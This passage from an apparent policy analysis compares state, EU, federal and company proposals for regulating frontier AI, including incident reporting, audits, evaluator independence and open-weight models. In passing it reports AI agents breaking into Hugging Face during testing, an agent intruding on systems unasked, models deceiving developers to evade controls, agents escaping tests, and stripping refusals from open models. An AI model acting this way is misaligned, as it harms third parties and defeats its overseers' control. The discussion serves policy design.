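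A capability trigger depends on what a model can do. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each level, as the US government already does for nuclear facilities. Even a small model would face strict rules if it could break into hardened networks. But this trigger has all the weaknesses of the tests it relies on. It could miss a dangerous model if evaluators ran it in a poor scaffold, and it could catch a defensive tool whose purpose is to find flaws. Someone also has to decide which new models to test.

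It makes sense to use compute to choose which models to test, and then to base the safeguards on the test results. The EU partly does this. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as models above it, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

### Which harms count

New York's law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evading the control of its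 developer or user. California's definition is nearly the same.

Most of the intrusions disclosed by companies would fall outside this definition. If a break-in cost each dental practice $50,000, an attacker would have to hit more than 20,000 practices in one incident to pass $1 billion. Even then, the attack would not count as a cyberattack under the definition if a person was closely directing the agent, as some attackers did in 2026. Help with a biological weapon counts however closely a person is involved. The definition therefore suits biological misuse and agents that act alone much better than organised hacking.

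### What three states require

California's governor signed *SB 53* in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, release reports on new models and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

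New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act shortens the usual reporting deadline to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also fund the state office that administers the law. The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not.

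Under the RAISE Act, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework also breaks the law, so some of the promises companies now make voluntarily will become binding. But a company can still change those promises. It has to publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days of a major change, so it could weaken a safeguard, release a model the same week and explain the change afterwards.

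The list of reportable incidents is also short. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, which may come long after the theft. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did little economic damage. It might count only under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and then only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could argue either way. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in applying its law to affect AI policy elsewhere in the US and abroad. New York and Illinois have already borrowed much of that law.

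Illinois became the first state to require independent audits when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an outside auditor every year. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, with the same maximum penalties as in New York. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 or 24 hours, depending on the danger, according to *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (Illinois Senate GOP, 2026).

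These audits will check whether a company complies, not whether its model is safe. A company could pass by following an undemanding framework.

### What the EU requires

The EU's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models released before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

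A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and then assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, even with fewer than 50 casualties and less than $1 billion in damage.

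The Commission does not approve models before release. It can demand information, run its own evaluation and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company that earns $20 billion a year (an invented figure), the highest European fine would be $600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. New York's highest penalty for a first violation would be about 26 minutes' revenue. A company that cared only about money might pay New York's penalty rather than comply. Most companies also care about bad publicity and government contracts, so even a small penalty may have some effect.

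### Limits without a statute

The US government has also restricted models without a new law. President Trump issued an executive order on AI in 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted it to go further and make testing compulsory. The White House nevertheless asked OpenAI in June 2026 to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, the generation that includes GPT-5.6 Sol.

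A request like this lets officials act within days, on evidence that no legislature foresaw, without having to prove that a model meets a statutory definition. But OpenAI had no statute under which to appeal, outsiders had no published standard for judging the decision, and competitors could not tell whether they would be treated the same way. A later administration could also stop making such requests.

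The White House has since asked for more. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence advocates steps similar to his own proposal for evaluators inside companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They describe approval before release as effectively the administration's current approach.

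### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would turn the administration's approach into a licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards.

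Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. It exists only as a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican. It would let CAISI, the government's testing body, require developers to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep people in charge of AI research. Representative Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties and emergency powers in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

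None of the bills would preempt, or override, stronger state laws, a marked change from earlier in the year. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July with Republican sponsors, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a power to block models with an override of state laws. Two days after that report, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders, asking them not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones and calling for standards set by the government, not the companies (ARI, 2026).

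Binding rules are far from certain to become law. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, but a Columbia University professor quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the administration to veto any such law. Supporters would then need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override the veto.

### What the companies propose

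Anthropic has published or circulated three versions of its position in six months. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework that combined duties for developers with public spending on resilience. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

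Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a confidential draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers and that leaked in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would preempt some state laws. It would also let developers pay their evaluators if the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". Anthropic said the bill represented its June framework, but letting developers pay their evaluators is hard to reconcile with evaluators having no financial ties to developers.

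Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The draft's use of the word "imminent" is a good reason to take this criticism seriously. Tests that show a model is able to cause $1 billion in damage can hardly show that somebody is about to use it that way. By the time officials had such evidence, they might have only days to act.

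Amodei's outline of 30 November is much stronger, though it is an essay, not a bill. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could stop training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei also wants a waiting period before a much more capable model may help improve its successors, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it help develop later ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should "primarily be a floor", with states free to go further in most areas.

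OpenAI's June proposal relies on a stronger CAISI to evaluate frontier models and on a national resilience plan. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the duties the proposal lists are steps in a sequence, with prerequisites it doesn't state. For example, Congress could order severe-risk evaluations tomorrow, but they would mean little until CAISI had the staff and methods to carry them out.

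Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also covers the people who use models. Companies that sell large amounts of computing power or access to high-risk abilities would have to identify their customers and watch for signs of serious misuse. Each agent would have an identifiable owner and only the permissions its task requires. These rules could help when the danger of a request depends on who makes it, as it does with a thief, but anyone running an open model on their own computer would avoid the checks.

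The table compares who would judge a model and when the government could step in.

| Proposal | Who would test | When the government could step in |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | When it considered a model dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Before release, since advanced models would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | When a model failed federal standards or seemed unacceptably dangerous |
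| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators | When a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage was imminent |
| Amodei's November outline | Government agencies or organisations they license | When training, internal use or release posed an unacceptable risk |
| Microsoft's December framework | The government, for the most advanced models | In stages, from demands for information to limits on computing power |

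### A model with Astra's results

Suppose a company is preparing to release a model with the same test results as GPT-6.2 Astra, which, without its safeguards, defeated Zero Energy in all twelve runs. The company used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model and earns well over $500 million a year.

Under New York's law, once it takes effect, the company would need a published safety framework, a disclosure statement on file with the state, and proof that it had paid its share of the regulator's costs. By the day of release, it would have to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, the results, and the extent of outsiders' involvement. It could leave out details that would help attackers. It would also need to have in place any safeguards it had promised in its framework. It could then release the model without anyone's approval, even if the test results were alarming.

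In the EU, the company would have notified the Commission long before. It would have to evaluate the model's hacking ability and reduce the risk, perhaps with classifiers and limits on who gets full access. If it had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, it would also have to explain to the Commission, in a report submitted by the time of release, why it considered the remaining risk acceptable. It could release the model without approval, but the Commission could later order it to add safeguards or withdraw the model.

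Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model before even the company's own staff could put it to use, and it would have to meet federal standards. Nobody has written those standards yet, and the outcome would depend heavily on whether evaluators tested the model with or without its safeguards. A model with these results would probably fail if tested without them, which would keep it from defenders too, but the public version might pass with its safeguards in place. Testing both ways would be better. Regulators could use the results without safeguards to decide how well the company must protect the weights and who may have full access, and the results with safeguards to decide whether the public may use the model.

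The SAFE AI Act might also come too late for such a model. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it will grow about 14-fold in that time. At AISI's older estimate of eight months, it will grow almost fivefold. To shorten the delay, Congress could start with duties that companies can already meet, such as reporting incidents and giving evaluators access, and add detailed standards later.

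### Who pays when a model does harm

Only New York's attorney general can enforce the state's RAISE Act, so patients whose records were stolen could not sue the developer under it, though they could still sue under other laws. The developer could argue that someone else was responsible, since misuse always involves another person.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That description fits the receptionist's agent, which nobody had asked to break in, much better than the thief's agent, whose user intended the break-in.

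Amodei would hold companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care and divide responsibility according to fault. He also thinks a company should not escape liability just by complying with AI regulations. In a misuse case, a court could then ask whether the developer had ignored warnings about the thief's account or left a known jailbreak unfixed. This seems fairer than making the developer pay for every crime, but patients would have to prove carelessness using records that mostly belong to the company.

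### Evaluators who cannot stop a release

An evaluator who finds a serious danger may have no way to act on it. The auditors in Illinois will report on a company's compliance but cannot halt a release. Under Anthropic's October draft, evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk, and a company could release the model in that time. Lawmakers could require that a serious finding automatically suspend the release for a short, fixed period while a public authority makes the legal decision. The evaluator would then settle only the technical question.

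Companies may also look for a lenient evaluator. Suppose each evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of missing a given danger, independently of the others. A company that could quietly consult five of them and submit the most favourable report would have about a 67 per cent chance of getting a model with that danger past evaluation. If an authority assigned the evaluator, the chance would stay at 20 per cent. Anthropic's June framework proposed such a system, with ratings for evaluators.

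If the authority assigned two evaluators and required both to approve the model, the chance would fall to 4 per cent. But if each evaluator also wrongly rejected one safe model in ten, the share of safe models held back would rise from 10 to 19 per cent. Requiring both approvals is probably worthwhile only for the most dangerous abilities.

### Deadlines and scarce expertise

Companies reasonably want a regulator to decide by a fixed date. A law could let a company release its model if the regulator misses that date, but this would reward companies for submitting models when the regulator is busiest. Suppose a regulator can properly test four models a month and ten arrive at once. With a one-month deadline, six would reach the public untested. If a missed deadline counted as a refusal instead, the regulator could block harmless models by being slow.

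If the regulator missed its deadline, the rules could instead allow a limited release to vetted defenders, while the public release waited for a decision. They could also give the regulator one extension if it explained why it needed more time, and stop the clock whenever the company was slow to provide information. These measures would not help for long if the regulator was permanently short of staff.

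Few people can run these tests well. Even a range as hard as Zero Energy no longer stops the newest models, so a regulator would have to keep building harder tests, and a law that named a particular test would soon be out of date. Fees like New York's could fund this work without depending on annual public budgets. Microsoft suggests building on existing industry methods while leaving the important decisions to governments. That would save time, but regulators would still need enough experts of their own to recognise when an industry method made models look safer than they were.

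### Political favouritism

An administration with the power to block models could use it to reward friends. It could approve one company's model in a week and leave a critic's waiting for months, and outsiders would not know whether the tests justified the difference. Amodei's June proposal would limit the power to four kinds of risk, and his November outline adds a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

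That process could require the regulator to publish its standards in advance, give comparable models the same tests and write down its reasons for every decision. Companies could challenge a refusal in court. Outsiders also need a way to challenge an approval, since favouritism can lead a regulator to approve a dangerous model as easily as to refuse a safe one. Where the written reasons include details that would help attackers, judges could review a confidential version.

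Narrowing the grounds for blocking, as Anthropic's October draft does, also leaves less room for favouritism, but it weakens honest officials as well as dishonest ones. Published reasons and court review mainly constrain the dishonest ones.

### Models that never leave the company

New York's law defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone outside the company, so the report due at release doesn't apply to a model that only employees use. But large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that covered about a week, so a quarterly summary might have arrived long after the damage.

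The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's outline would both apply before internal use. That may be too late for some dangers, because the Hugging Face breach happened during testing. A rule for testing could require developers to isolate tests from the internet and to have a way to stop agents that escape. Microsoft proposes an independently controlled "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or shut down a high-risk system. A rule could also shorten the reporting interval for models that pass a hacking threshold. None of these measures would require the government to approve every experiment.

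### Open weights

Most powers in these laws and bills, including the EU's power to order a recall, depend on the company still controlling its model. The EU exempts open-weight models from some lighter duties but still applies its systemic-risk duties to them. But those duties are mostly useful before anyone downloads the weights.

Regulators could therefore test an open-weight model as an attacker would use it, after removing its refusals with further training. They could also compare it with open models that people already have, since blocking a model that adds no new dangerous ability would burden honest users without stopping attackers. If the model did add one, a mandatory delay before public release could give defenders early access. The two weeks that Z.ai allowed for GLM-5.3 would be too short for a dental practice that installs updates once a month, and a developer beyond the law's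 reach could ignore the delay.
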